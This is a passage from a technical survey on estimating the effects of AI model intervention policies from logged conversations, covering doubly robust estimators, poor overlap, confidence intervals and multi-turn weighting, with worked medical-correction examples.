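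An outcome model can predict well and still give a biased effect estimate if the log lacks a confounder. Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of scoring replies from text features. Estimates from the scoring model that learned only from logged outcomes varied little but were biased by users' choice of model. Some designs nevertheless rely on the outcome model alone. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the weights because its method first sorts replies into groups that occur in similar contexts, which limits how far the model has to extrapolate.

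Analysts can also use a language model to predict the outcome. Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, tried this with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. When they asked it whether each of 1,003 defendants would be arrested again, it predicted that none would. The predictions became useful when the researchers instead showed it two defendants at a time, asked which was more likely to reoffend, and counted how often it picked each one. They asked about each pair in both orders because the model slightly favoured the first case. The largest gains came from a trial of open access to scientific papers, where the model compared abstracts that an ordinary regression could not use. In one setting, precision improved as much as it would have with nearly 50% more papers.

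*Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models* (De Bartolomeis, Abad et al., 2025) builds a separate doubly robust estimator from each of several language models and averages them with a standard estimator that uses only the experiment's data. The weights are chosen to minimize the variance, so poor predictions have little influence. In the paper's tests, the combined estimator matched the precision of the standard one with up to 20% fewer participants. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) uses a language model to predict each participant's outcome under the treatment they did not receive, and relies more on these predictions for the kinds of people whose real outcomes they track closely.

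These methods tolerate even badly biased predictions because the experimenter knows the propensities, which makes the second bracket of the bias formula zero. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, also rely on known propensities when they randomize interventions on AI agents. A company that saved its assistant's true propensities would be protected in the same way if its log also contained everything that affected the decision. If an analyst has to estimate the propensities, a language model's mistakes can bias the result.

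### Expert guesses about the action not taken

Experts can also guess what would have happened if the assistant had acted differently. A nurse could read a conversation in which the assistant said nothing about the medicine and guess the chance of harm if it had corrected the user. Adding such guesses to the log as extra conversations would change the mix of contexts and could bias the estimate by any amount, even if every guess were right.

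*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares three doubly robust estimators. One uses the guesses only to train the outcome model, one uses them only as outcomes in the weighted residual, and one does both. If the guesses are right on average, all three estimators are unbiased. If the guesses are biased, only the first remains unbiased, provided that the propensities are known and the logging policy sometimes took each action the target policy would take. The other two have the same bias, which grows with the error in the guesses.

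The constructed example shows why. Suppose nurses guess that 3% of routine users would come to harm after a correction, when the truth is 1%, but are right about everything else. If the guesses go into the outcome model, it predicts 3% for these users. The residuals from the real outcomes of the 95 corrected routine users average −2 points, which cancels the error, so the estimated rate of harm under universal correction is still 2.45%. Now suppose instead that nurses make a guess for every conversation, and each guess counts in the residual as much as a logged outcome. Guesses then make up 99.9% of the evidence about correcting routine users. The estimated rate of harm under universal correction becomes 4.35%, so correction appears to raise harm by 0.45 points.

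Mandyam and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of exercise reminders and sepsis treatment. Biased guesses increased the error much more than noisy ones did, but using the guesses only in the outcome model kept the error fairly steady. They then used hospital records of patients treated under one potassium dosing policy to predict the results of another. OpenAI's o1 model supplied the guesses by predicting patients' potassium levels after doses they had not received. With 100 guesses, the estimator that used them only in the outcome model had the smallest error. Further guesses helped at first and then made little difference.

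The hospital test was less favourable than the theory because the researchers had to estimate both dosing policies. An outcome model trained with the guesses also did almost as well without any weights, which suggests it was already fairly accurate.

### A health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae used a doubly robust estimator for part of their health-coach study. Seven students uploaded data from Apple's Health app and talked with the coach over several days. The coach could search the web, run code to analyse their data, and email reminders. The log contains 350 turns in 23 sessions, and the students rated 280 of them from one to five stars.

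The researchers estimated both the propensities and the probability that a user would rate each turn. For satisfaction, they used a doubly robust estimator that weighted each residual for the coach's action and for the chance of a rating. For tool success and engagement, they used only self-normalized weighting, so those estimates had no outcome model to compensate for the large errors in the tool propensities. They capped the importance weights at 50, which affected about one turn.

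| Policy | Tool success plus engagement | Satisfaction | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use tools | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use tools | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for health literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using tools has the best combined score, but on both components it does worse than never using them. This is partly because the combined score weights the components differently. A successful tool call counts as +1, a failed one as −1, and a turn without tools as 0. The first column adds this value to engagement without weighting either. The combined score weights tool success by 0.5 for users with high health literacy and 0.2 for the others, and engagement by 0.2 for everyone.

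The score of 0.328 for never using tools therefore comes entirely from engagement, and contributes only 0.07 to the combined score. Tools in the log worked about 81% of the time, which adds about 0.62 points per turn. If that rate held under a policy of always using tools, the policy's engagement score would be about −0.39. For users with high literacy, tool success and engagement would together contribute about 0.23 to the combined score. The policy's lead thus depends on the choice to weight tool success two and a half times as heavily as engagement for these users, and is not evidence that they were better off.

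Even so, by this rough calculation the different weights could explain at most 0.17 of the reported 0.26 lead. The score for never using tools is also hard to reconstruct. Satisfaction would have to lower it by only 0.02, but an average of −0.623, with a weight of 0.3 or 0.6, would normally lower it by at least 0.19. Ozolcer and Bae note that the columns use different scales and estimators and do not add up, so readers can't check the combined score against its published components.

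The researchers also divided users into four subgroups by health literacy and self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability to cope). For users with low literacy and high self-efficacy, always using tools scored 0.315 lower than never using them on tool success and engagement, and 1.436 standard deviations lower on satisfaction. For users with high literacy and low self-efficacy, always using tools scored 0.595 higher on tool success and engagement, and 0.525 standard deviations higher on satisfaction.

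With seven people in four subgroups, each of these figures may describe only one or two people. The confidence intervals for the combined scores come from resampling sessions, which treats sessions with the same student as independent. Ozolcer and Bae found that user identity explained only 1.6% of the variation in ratings, which would make this less of a problem, but seven users are too few to estimate that percentage well. The study is a reason to check subgroups before adopting a policy with a good average score, but it can't show how many users dislike heavy tool use or whether literacy and self-efficacy are the reason.

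## Why the estimates fail when interventions are rare and concentrated

In the constructed example, weighting and doubly robust estimators are correct only on average over many logs, and a company has just one. Its estimate can be off by several points even if the company knows every propensity and has recorded every confounder, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 95 routine conversations in which the assistant corrected the user.

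### Few corrections, concentrated corrections and none

Analysts use "poor overlap" for several situations that have different consequences. Interventions may be rare in every context, concentrated in unusual conversations, or absent from some contexts.

Rarity alone is a fairly small problem here. Suppose the assistant made the same number of corrections, 1,095, but chose the conversations completely at random. The best possible estimate of the average effect would then have a standard error of 0.43 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval centred on the true effect would run from −2.3 to −0.6 percentage points, which would be enough to show that correction helps.

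In the actual log, 1,000 of the corrections are in the 5% of conversations that are high-risk, and the best possible standard error is 0.97 points. If the assistant corrected half of the high-risk users instead of a fifth, there would be 1,500 more corrections, but the standard error would still be 0.97. Correcting 0.2% of routine users instead of 0.1% would reduce the standard error to 0.69 with only 95 more corrections.

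If the assistant never corrected routine users, the average effect over all conversations would be unidentifiable, meaning it could not be determined from logs of any size. Correction might lower harm among routine users from 2% to zero, or it might raise harm to 5%. The logs would be the same in both cases, because no routine user is ever corrected, but the average effect would be a fall of 2.4 percentage points in the first case and a rise of 2.35 in the second. An outcome model would still produce an estimate, but only by assuming that routine users respond to correction much as high-risk users do. The effect among high-risk users would remain identifiable, as would the effect of a policy that changes only how the assistant treats them.

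The propensity may be above zero even if the log contains no routine corrections. If the propensity were 0.003%, about 6% of logs this size would contain none. The company can often tell if it is zero by checking whether a fixed rule, such as the two-hour pause after Claude's crisis banner, prevents the intervention.

A larger log may not be more informative either. *Inference on Finite Population Treatment Effects Under Limited Overlap* (Hong, Leung and Li, 2018) analyses groups whose propensity moves towards zero or one as the sample grows. In the constructed example, if a company collected a million conversations but its assistant corrected only 0.01% of routine users, it would again have 95 corrected routine conversations and a standard error of 0.97 points.

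### The best precision this log allows

These standard errors come from the efficiency bound, the smallest variance that a well-behaved estimator can have in large samples without further assumptions about how outcomes depend on the context. Rothe (2015), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for Average Treatment Effects under Limited Overlap*, gives the formula for the average effect, which in the notation used here is

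$$V=\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\sigma_1^2(X)}{e(X)}+\frac{\sigma_0^2(X)}{1-e(X)}+\bigl(\tau(X)-\tau\bigr)^2\right].$$

Here $\sigma_1^2(x)$ and $\sigma_0^2(x)$ are the variances of the outcome with and without correction in context $x$, and $\tau(x)$ is the effect of correction there. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)$. The best possible standard error is $\sqrt{V/n}$. In the constructed example, $V$ has these parts:

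| Source of uncertainty | Contribution to $V$ |
|---|---|
| Outcomes of corrected routine users | 9.405 |
| Outcomes of corrected high-risk users | 0.053 |
| Outcomes of uncorrected users | 0.034 |
| Difference in effect between the two types | 0.0004 |
| Total | 9.49 |

Dividing by 100,000 and taking the square root gives 0.97 percentage points. The 95 corrected routine conversations account for 99% of the variance, although they make up less than 0.1% of the log.

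Inverse propensity weighting with the true propensities has a standard error of 0.98 points, which is close to the bound. An interval centred on the true effect runs from −3.4 to +0.5 points, so it is compatible with both a large benefit and slight harm. The log should contain only about one harmful outcome among the corrected routine users, and each such outcome moves the estimate by one point.

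Even a doubly robust estimator with a perfect outcome model only reaches the bound of 0.97, because the model can't predict whether a particular log will contain none, one or three of these harmful outcomes.

The bound is finite here because no propensity is below 0.001. In a real log, propensities may come arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. The average effect is then still identifiable, but the bound can be infinite, depending on how many conversations have very small propensities. Dorn (2025), in *How Much Weak Overlap Can Doubly Robust T-Statistics Handle?*, describes this with a number $\gamma$, where the share of conversations with a propensity below $\pi$ shrinks roughly like $\pi^{\gamma-1}$. The bound is finite if $\gamma$ is above 2 and can be infinite if it is below 2. When $\gamma$ is 2, about as many conversations have propensities between 0 and 1% as between 1% and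 2%.

With an infinite bound, estimates still improve as the log grows, but more slowly. In the worst case Dorn considers, halving the error takes sixteen times as many conversations, instead of the usual four times.

### What a wrong outcome model costs

The outcome model that ignores risk predicts harm for 27.5% of corrected users. Using it doesn't bias the doubly robust estimate if the propensities are right, but it raises the standard error from 0.97 to about 2.8 points, nearly three times that of weighting alone.

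Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, give a formula that explains this. They write the difference between a doubly robust estimate and the true average effect among the people in the sample as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(A_i-\hat e(X_i)\bigr)\left[\frac{Y_i(1)-\hat m(X_i,1)}{\hat e(X_i)}+\frac{Y_i(0)-\hat m(X_i,0)}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\right].$$

Even when the propensities are correct, $A_i-\hat e(X_i)$ is not zero for any single conversation, because the assistant either corrected the user or did not. These differences average to zero over many logs but not within one. For each conversation, the formula multiplies the difference by the outcome model's error and divides by the propensity, which may be tiny.

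In the constructed example, each corrected routine user who avoids harm has a residual of −27.5 points and a weight of 1,000, and so lowers the estimate by 0.27 points. About 95 such corrections are needed to cancel the model's overprediction. The actual number varies by about 10 from log to log, which alone moves the estimate by about 2.6 points. In the earlier log with 110 corrected routine users, the estimated rate of harm under universal correction would be −1.5%.

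Plain weighting avoids this problem because it amounts to predicting no harm for anyone, which is nearly right for routine users. Adding a model that is badly wrong about those users makes the estimate worse than plain weighting would.

The analyst can fix this particular model by dividing the weighted residuals by the total weight instead of by $n$. The constant prediction then cancels, which gives the self-normalized estimate, with a standard error of about 0.99 points. This wouldn't fully protect against a model whose errors vary between contexts.

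### Simulations with poor overlap

Yang and colleagues tested how much overlap matters by simulating studies in which the true effect was 1. Each study had 500 subjects with six recorded traits, which affected both the chance of treatment and a continuous outcome. The researchers varied the share of subjects who received treatment and how strongly the traits determined who received it. They ran 10,000 simulations for each setting.

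The table gives the root mean squared error when both models were correct. This measures the typical error, with extra weight on large errors. Trimming here drops subjects with propensities below 0.05 or above 0.95. Overlap weighting gives the most weight to subjects who were about as likely to be treated as not.

| Estimator | 40% treated, good overlap | 40% treated, poor overlap | 10% treated, good overlap | 10% treated, poor overlap |
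|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 2.31 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.19 | 1.04 | 0.65 | 2.00 |
| Outcome regression | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Doubly robust, trimmed | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Overlap weighting | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The doubly robust estimator's error roughly doubled when treatment was made rarer and roughly quadrupled when it was made more concentrated. Both changes together increased the error 21-fold, to more than twice the size of the effect. In that setting, 68% of subjects had propensities below 0.05 or above 0.95. The error came from variance rather than bias, since the estimator's average was still within 0.01 of the truth.

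With 10% treated and poor overlap, making the outcome model wrong by replacing one trait with its square raised the doubly robust error from 2.31 to 4.06. The same wrong model without weights had an error of only 1.13, nearly all of it bias. When only the propensity model was wrong, the doubly robust error fell to 0.89. A wrong propensity model can produce less extreme weights than the right one, and a correct outcome model then keeps the estimate unbiased.

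Trimming and overlap weighting look excellent in the simulation, but it favours them. The treatment had the same effect on everyone, so dropping or down-weighting some subjects couldn't change the effect being estimated. In the constructed example, trimming conversations with propensities below 0.05 would remove every routine conversation and give an estimated fall of 10 points, when the average fall is 1.45. That estimate would be right for high-risk users but of little use for everyone else.

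Trimming can also remove the protection that doubly robust estimators offer. In the simulations for *Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (2023), which concerns comparisons of changes over time, trimming caused little bias when the outcome model was correct. When only the propensities were correct, the bias grew with the trimming threshold. Yang and colleagues found almost no such bias, but they used a constant effect.

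Poor overlap can do less damage in real data than in the simulations. Yang and colleagues compared two operations for uterine fibroids using records of 1,060 patients, many of whom had propensities near 0 or 1. The estimated difference in quality of life was 4.93 points (standard error 1.79) with the doubly robust method and 3.55 points (standard error 1.67) with overlap weighting. But about half of these patients had each operation, so the log of an assistant that rarely intervenes is probably closer to the worst simulated setting.

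### Why normal confidence intervals mislead

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that estimates from different logs would follow a normal distribution and that the analyst can estimate the standard error well from one log. Both assumptions fail in the constructed example. The standard error of 0.98 points comes from the true harm rates, which an analyst would not know. An analyst with known propensities would instead get one of these results, depending on how many corrected routine users came to harm (all other counts are at their expected values):

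| Harmful outcomes | Probability | Estimated effect | Estimated standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | −2.4 | 0.11 | −2.6 to −2.2 |
| 1 | 37% | −1.4 | 1.01 | −3.4 to +0.6 |
| 2 | 17% | −0.4 | 1.42 | −3.2 to +2.4 |
| 3 | 6% | +0.6 | 1.74 | −2.8 to +4.0 |

The true effect is −1.45, but the nominal 95% interval misses it in 39% of logs. The interval is also narrowest in those logs. They contain no harmful outcomes among corrected routine users, so the analyst would be very confident that correction works much better than it does. A doubly robust estimator doesn't help, because an outcome model fitted to such a log would estimate that correction prevents all harm to routine users. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) says that standard methods tend to "fail silently" when the effective sample size is small, and this is an extreme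 case.

*Demystifying Double Robustness* (Kang and Schafer, 2008) showed early on that a few records can dominate an estimate. The paper simulated a survey with missing answers and a true mean of 210. Estimating that mean is the same statistical problem as estimating the rate of harm if everyone received a correction. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the four traits that mattered, so the model of who answered and the model of the answers were both wrong. Ordinary checks revealed little, and the models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct models.

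Over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each, the root mean squared error was 1.7 for regression, 12.1 for self-normalized weighting and 157 for a standard doubly robust estimator. Half of the doubly robust estimates were within 5.3 of the truth, so a few samples with enormous weights caused most of that estimator's error. Its error rose from 13 with samples of 200 people to 157 with samples of 1,000, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include someone with a tiny estimated propensity.

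Kang and Schafer concede that one artificial example can't represent every problem. Regression did well partly because the traits predicted the outcome closely, which is unlikely for harm after a conversation. Some other doubly robust estimators also did far better than the standard one. One of these, which sorted people into five groups by propensity and added the groups to the regression, had an error of 2.1. The example shows how badly the standard estimator can fail when both models are slightly wrong and some propensities are near zero, but it doesn't show that regression is generally safer.

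Ma and Wang (2018) show in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting* that when overlap is very weak, with Dorn's $\gamma$ below 2, weighted estimates don't approach a normal distribution even as the sample grows. Their distribution can be lopsided, with rare errors that are much larger in one direction. The standard bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data, fails too. In the constructed example it would reproduce the mistake, because the log has no harmful outcomes among corrected routine users, so no resample can contain one.

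Rothe studied the milder case in which propensities are small but not arbitrarily close to zero. A confidence interval's accuracy then depends on the number of observations in the smallest relevant group, not the size of the whole sample. In simulations with 1,000 subjects, the usual interval was accurate when the smallest group had at least 25 subjects. When that group had only two, the interval's coverage was almost 25 percentage points below the nominal 95%.

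The 95 corrected routine users are not enough, even though they would be plenty by that standard, because Rothe's simulated outcomes were continuous, while harm is a rare yes-or-no event. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) shows that the normal interval for a simple percentage often has the wrong coverage, and that textbook rules about when it is safe to use are unreliable. For rare outcomes, the number of events is a better guide than the number of conversations.

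An exact calculation gives a much wider interval for the average effect. If 3.8% of corrected routine users came to harm, a group of 95 would still contain no harmful outcomes 2.5% of the time. A log with no harmful outcomes is therefore compatible with any rate up to about 3.8%, which is higher than the 2% among uncorrected routine users. The interval should run from about −2.4 to +1.2 points, not from −2.6 to −2.2.

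Dorn is more optimistic about doubly robust estimators. The usual confidence interval can become accurate in large samples even if the efficiency bound is infinite, as long as the analyst caps the largest weights suitably and estimates both models well enough. In one simulation with very weak overlap, 95% intervals contained the true value 93.5% of the time with 10,000 observations and 95.3% with 100,000.

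For smaller samples, Dorn suggests widening the interval according to the kurtosis of the estimator's terms, which measures how much of their spread comes from rare extreme values. In the constructed example, a log with one harmful outcome among corrected routine users would have about two effective degrees of freedom. The analyst would replace 1.96 with about 4.2, and the interval would run from −5.6 to +2.8. In a log with no such outcome, the same calculation gives about 1,500 degrees of freedom and doesn't meaningfully widen the interval, because it can't account for extreme values missing from the log.

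### Diagnostics to report

The total number of conversations says little about how much evidence a log contains. An analyst should report the number of interventions and of outcome events separately for each kind of context, along with how much a single event can change the result. For the constructed example, the report would include these figures:

| Diagnostic | High-risk | Routine |
|---|---|---|
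| Conversations | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Corrections | 1,000 | 95 |
| Expected harmful outcomes after correction | 300 | 0.95 |
| Propensity | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Change in the estimate from one harmful outcome after correction | 0.005 points | 1 point |

In real logs, the analyst first has to find the contexts where interventions are scarce. Rothe did this for a job-training programme with a decision tree, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data into groups by simple rules. The data covered 185 participants and 2,490 non-participants. One of the resulting groups contained 2,022 people with higher past earnings, only 0.35% of whom had taken part. A tree fitted to the recorded facts about conversations could show, for instance, that an assistant almost never corrects people who write in a certain language. The analyst should report any group with no interventions separately, because the log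 contains no evidence about the effect of intervening there.

A histogram of the propensities shows whether the problem extends beyond a few groups. Ma and Wang suggest comparing the part near zero with a flat distribution. If the bars rise towards zero, the normal approximation is doubtful. Recorded propensities are best for this, because fitted ones can be too extreme.

The effective sample size also belongs in the report, calculated separately for conversations with and without an intervention. For the corrected conversations here it is about 105, low enough to be a warning sign. But the usual formula uses only the weights, so the value would be the same however common harm was. A high value doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate either, as Landesberg and Narayan found with smoothed weights.

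Analysts should present the outcome model, weighting and doubly robust estimates side by side. A large gap between them suggests that a model is wrong or that a few weights dominate. The estimates can also agree and be wrong. In a log with no harmful outcome among corrected routine users, all three would give the same wrong answer of −2.4 points. Rothe recommends reporting results for both the original and the trimmed population, so that readers can see how much depends on the sparse region. Kang and Schafer caution against simply deleting the records with the largest weights, because those records are the most informative about people whose outcomes are missing.

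The analyst can also test the confidence interval by simulating logs with the same contexts and propensities and a known effect, then counting how often the interval contains that effect. The simulations should include some harm rates that don't come from the log. If no corrected routine user in the log came to harm and the analyst sets their rate to zero, the interval will appear to work well. If the rate is set to 1% instead, the interval will miss the true effect in about 39% of simulated logs.

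## Interventions repeated over many turns

In the constructed example, the assistant has one chance to correct each user. A real assistant can intervene at every turn, and an early correction changes the rest of the conversation. A user who accepts it doesn't need a second one, while a user who resents it may argue or leave. Fresh and Shin add that people's own words influence them too, so a user who responds by defending the plan may become more attached to it.

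When a conversation continues, the effect of not correcting a user at one turn also depends on what the assistant does afterwards. As Tang and colleagues point out, an assistant that waits can still step in later, when it knows more.

Some studies avoid the problem by scoring each turn separately. Ozolcer and Bae did this with their health coach and don't claim to have measured a policy's value over whole conversations. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) trained an assistant on 1,600 conversations between pharmacists and patients and tested it on another 400. It compared each reply with what happened next in the real conversation, because no simulated patient was realistic enough. Turn-by-turn scores show how a new policy handles situations that the old policy produced, but not how it handles the different situations it would produce itself.

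### Why ordinary regression fails

Suppose the assistant gets a second chance to correct the users in the 5,000 high-risk conversations. As before, it corrects 20% of them at the first turn. Afterwards, 60% of the corrected users and 80% of the others still insist on stopping their medicine. The assistant then corrects half of the users who insist and a tenth of those who don't. Among users who insist, 50% come to harm without this second correction and 40% with it. Users who don't insist come to no harm.

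| Corrections | Insistent users | Other users | Harmful outcomes | Harm rate in the log | Harm rate if everyone were treated this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 720 | 800 | 34.5% | 40% |
| First turn only | 300 | 360 | 150 | 22.7% | 30% |
| Second turn only | 1,600 | 80 | 640 | 38.1% | 32% |
| Both turns | 300 | 40 | 120 | 35.3% | 24% |

Two corrections lower harm by 16 percentage points. A regression that doesn't adjust for insistence would instead give an increase of 0.8 points, because the assistant mostly gives second corrections to users who insist.

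Adjusting for insistence doesn't solve the problem. Among users who insist, the second correction correctly appears to lower harm by 10 points, but the first appears to do nothing, because it lowers harm only by making fewer users insist. Averaged over all users, the adjusted estimate is that two corrections lower harm by 7.6 points, less than half the true effect.

*Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Robins, Hernan and Brumback, 2000) describes the same dilemma in HIV treatment. Doctors used a patient's count of certain immune cells to decide whether to give the drug zidovudine, and the drug then changed the count. An analyst has to adjust for the count because it affects later treatment, but an ordinary regression should not include it because earlier treatment affects it.

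Adjusting for insistence can also make a useless correction look harmful, much as dropping conversations that end early made a useless correction look helpful. If only the less stubborn users back down when corrected, those who still insist will be unusually stubborn, and stubborn users may be more likely to come to harm with or without a correction. This bias arises even though stubbornness is not a missing confounder, since it can affect the assistant's decisions only through what the user says.

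### The weight of a whole conversation

Weighting can adjust for insistence without holding it fixed. Let $H_t$ be everything recorded before the decision at turn $t$, and $A_t$ the decision. The probability of a whole conversation is the product of the policy's probabilities for its decisions and the user's probabilities for their replies. If users respond to a given history in the same way under either policy, their probabilities cancel when we divide the conversation's probability under the target policy $\pi$ by its probability under the logging policy $\pi_0$. What remains is the trajectory weight:

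$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(A_t\mid H_t)}{\pi_0(A_t\mid H_t)}.$$

Unconfoundedness now has to hold at every turn, and so does overlap for every action that the target policy would take.

To evaluate a policy of always correcting, we give each conversation with two corrections a weight of $1/(0.2\times0.5)=10$ if the user insists and $1/(0.2\times0.1)=50$ if the user doesn't. The 340 conversations with two corrections then represent all 5,000, and their 120 harmful outcomes represent 1,200, which gives the correct rate of 24%.

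Multiplying many ratios makes the weights extremely uneven. Suppose that the logging policy intervenes at 1% of turns and the target policy at 5%, regardless of context. Each turn with an intervention multiplies the weight by 5, and each turn without one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The average squared ratio for one turn is

$$0.01\times 5^2+0.99\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.99}\right)^2\approx 1.1616.$$

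The average weight is 1, so after $T$ turns the effective sample size is about $n/1.1616^T$:

| Turns | Effective share of the log | Effective sample size from 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86,000 |
| 5 | 47% | 47,000 |
| 20 | about 1/20 | 5,000 |
| 50 | about 1/1,800 | 56 |

The standard formula, applied to the log itself, would typically give an effective sample size between 500 and 2,000 instead of 56. This is because the largest number of interventions in any one conversation is usually five or six, even among 100,000 conversations of 50 turns. About one such log in 15 contains a conversation with seven interventions. That conversation would have a weight of around 13,000, so if it ended in harm, it would raise the estimated harm rate by 13 percentage points.

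There are also more than a million possible patterns of intervening or not over 20 turns, and most never occur in the log. Robins and colleagues therefore combine the weights with a simple model, for example one in which harm depends only on the total number of corrections. This can estimate the effect of cumulative exposure if three corrections in a row have the same effect as three spread over an hour.

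### Four remedies and what they assume

Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, introduced per-decision weighting, which uses the fact that later decisions can't affect earlier outcomes. An outcome $Y_t$ recorded after turn $t$ gets only the ratios up to that turn:

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\prod_{s=1}^{t}\rho_{is}\right)Y_{it}.$$

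The estimate remains unbiased. In a 20-turn conversation from the example above, an outcome at turn 5 has an effective sample size of 47% of the log instead of 5%. But the method helps only if the outcome is a sum of results from separate turns, such as how often the user repeats the mistaken belief. A single harmful outcome at the end is still weighted by the full product.

Sequential doubly robust estimation adds an outcome model. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, treat each turn as a separate decision whose result includes everything that follows:

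1. On a separate part of the log, fit $\hat q(H_t,A_t)$, the predicted total outcome from turn $t$ onwards if the assistant takes action $A_t$ and then follows the target policy.
2. Average these predictions over the actions that the target policy might take at turn $t$, and call the result $\hat v(H_t)$.
3. Starting at the last turn, with $\hat V_{T+1}=0$, work backwards through each conversation with
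$$\hat V_t=\hat v(H_t)+\rho_t\bigl[Y_t+\hat V_{t+1}-\hat q(H_t,A_t)\bigr].$$
4. Average the first-turn values over all conversations.

For example, if an insistent user came to harm after two corrections and the outcome model is correct, the second-turn value for a policy of always correcting is $0.4+2(1-0.4)=1.6$, and the first-turn value is $0.24+5(1.6-0.24)=7.04$. Plain weighting would count this conversation as 10. Over all 5,000 conversations, the standard error falls from 2.2 to 1.8 points. As with a single decision, the estimate stays unbiased if the propensities are right, even if the outcome model is wrong.

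Jiang and Li tested a variant on records of a charity's emails to potential donors, each covering 22 rounds. It had the smallest errors of the methods they compared. However, they took the true values from a simulator fitted to the records, and the variant relies on an accurate model of how donors change between rounds.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) avoids the long product by weighting states according to how often each policy visits them. A state is a summary of the conversation at one turn. In a simple example, it records only whether the user insists. A user who insists at one turn has a 90% chance of insisting at the next, or 50% if the assistant corrects them. A user who isn't insisting has a 10% chance of starting. In the long run, users insist at 49% of turns if the assistant corrects at 1% of turns, and at 45% if it corrects at 5%. The largest weight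 is then about 5.3, however long the conversation lasts.

This works only if the state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. Here, an insistent user whom the assistant has corrected three times must be as likely to give in as one it has never corrected. Using the full history as the state avoids this assumption, but the weights then become the original products again.

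Fitted value functions estimate a policy's harm rate without weights. The analyst predicts harm from the history and action at the last turn, averages the predictions over the actions the target policy would take there, and uses this average as the outcome in a model of the turn before. In the two-turn example, always correcting leads to harm for 40% of users who insist and none of the others. A first correction leaves 60% insisting, so the predicted harm rate is 24%. This calculation accounts for the first correction's effect on how many users insist, which the failed regression did not. But the model must be able to represent the true values at every turn, and Jiang and Li warn that the bias from a wrong model is hard to measure from the log.

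### Lower bounds for long conversations

Jiang and Li also proved a limit on precision when the analyst makes no assumption about which histories are alike. Let $V(H_t)$ be the true expected outcome under the target policy after history $H_t$, and let $H_{T+1}$ include the final outcome. For one conversation, the variance of any unbiased estimator is at least

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T+1}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\prod_{s=1}^{t-1}\rho_s\right)^2\operatorname{Var}\bigl(V(H_t)\mid H_{t-1},A_{t-1}\bigr)\right].$$

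The squared products remain even if the outcome model is perfect. Suppose 10% of conversations end in harm and nothing earlier predicts which ones. With 100,000 conversations and the intervention rates of 1% and 5%, the smallest possible standard error is 0.42 points after 20 turns and 4.0 points after 50. Running the target policy on the same number of users would give about 0.1 points. The standard error of 1.8 points in the two-turn example is also the smallest possible.

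Fitted value functions can escape this bound because they may be biased, but they can also need a lot of data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs problems in which the models can represent the true values and the data cover the relevant states well, yet the amount of data required grows at least with the cube root of the number of states. A thousand times as many states then requires at least ten times as much data. This holds even with only three steps, so short conversations don't guarantee good estimates. These constructed problems are worst cases, and real conversations may have more structure that a model can use.

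Small errors can also build up when interventions don't affect later contexts. In *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues study policies whose choices depend on past rounds, in settings where each new context is independent of earlier ones, as when every round involves a new user. Their method reuses more of the log by allowing a small distortion in each round. If that distortion is at most 1%, they bound the error in the total score after 20 rounds at 2.1 out of a possible 20.

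### Predicting human ratings of dialogue systems

ENIGMA was an early attempt to apply these ideas to whole conversations. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) used it to predict how people would rate a new chatbot, based on logged conversations with other chatbots. ENIGMA weights those conversations by how often the new chatbot would reach the same states, and uses a pretrained language model to help recognize similar states. It doesn't need the logging policy's probabilities. It adds dummy turns to make all conversations the same length, and divides by the total weight because its estimates failed without that step.

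To check the predictions, the researchers had 20 people each talk five times with each of 24 flight-booking chatbots. They predicted each chatbot's scores using only conversations with the other 23. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.96, compared with 0.73 for a method that simulated the customer. Among the better chatbots, which are harder to tell apart, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.37.

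A second test used 3,316 existing conversations between people and 29 general chatbots. The average correlation was 0.97 with all the data and 0.73 with a tenth of it. It fell to 0.65 when the researchers removed conversations with chatbots similar to the one they were evaluating. That result matters most to a company whose new model behaves differently from its old one. Correlations don't show whether the predicted scores were accurate, since the correlation would be the same if every prediction were too high by the same amount.

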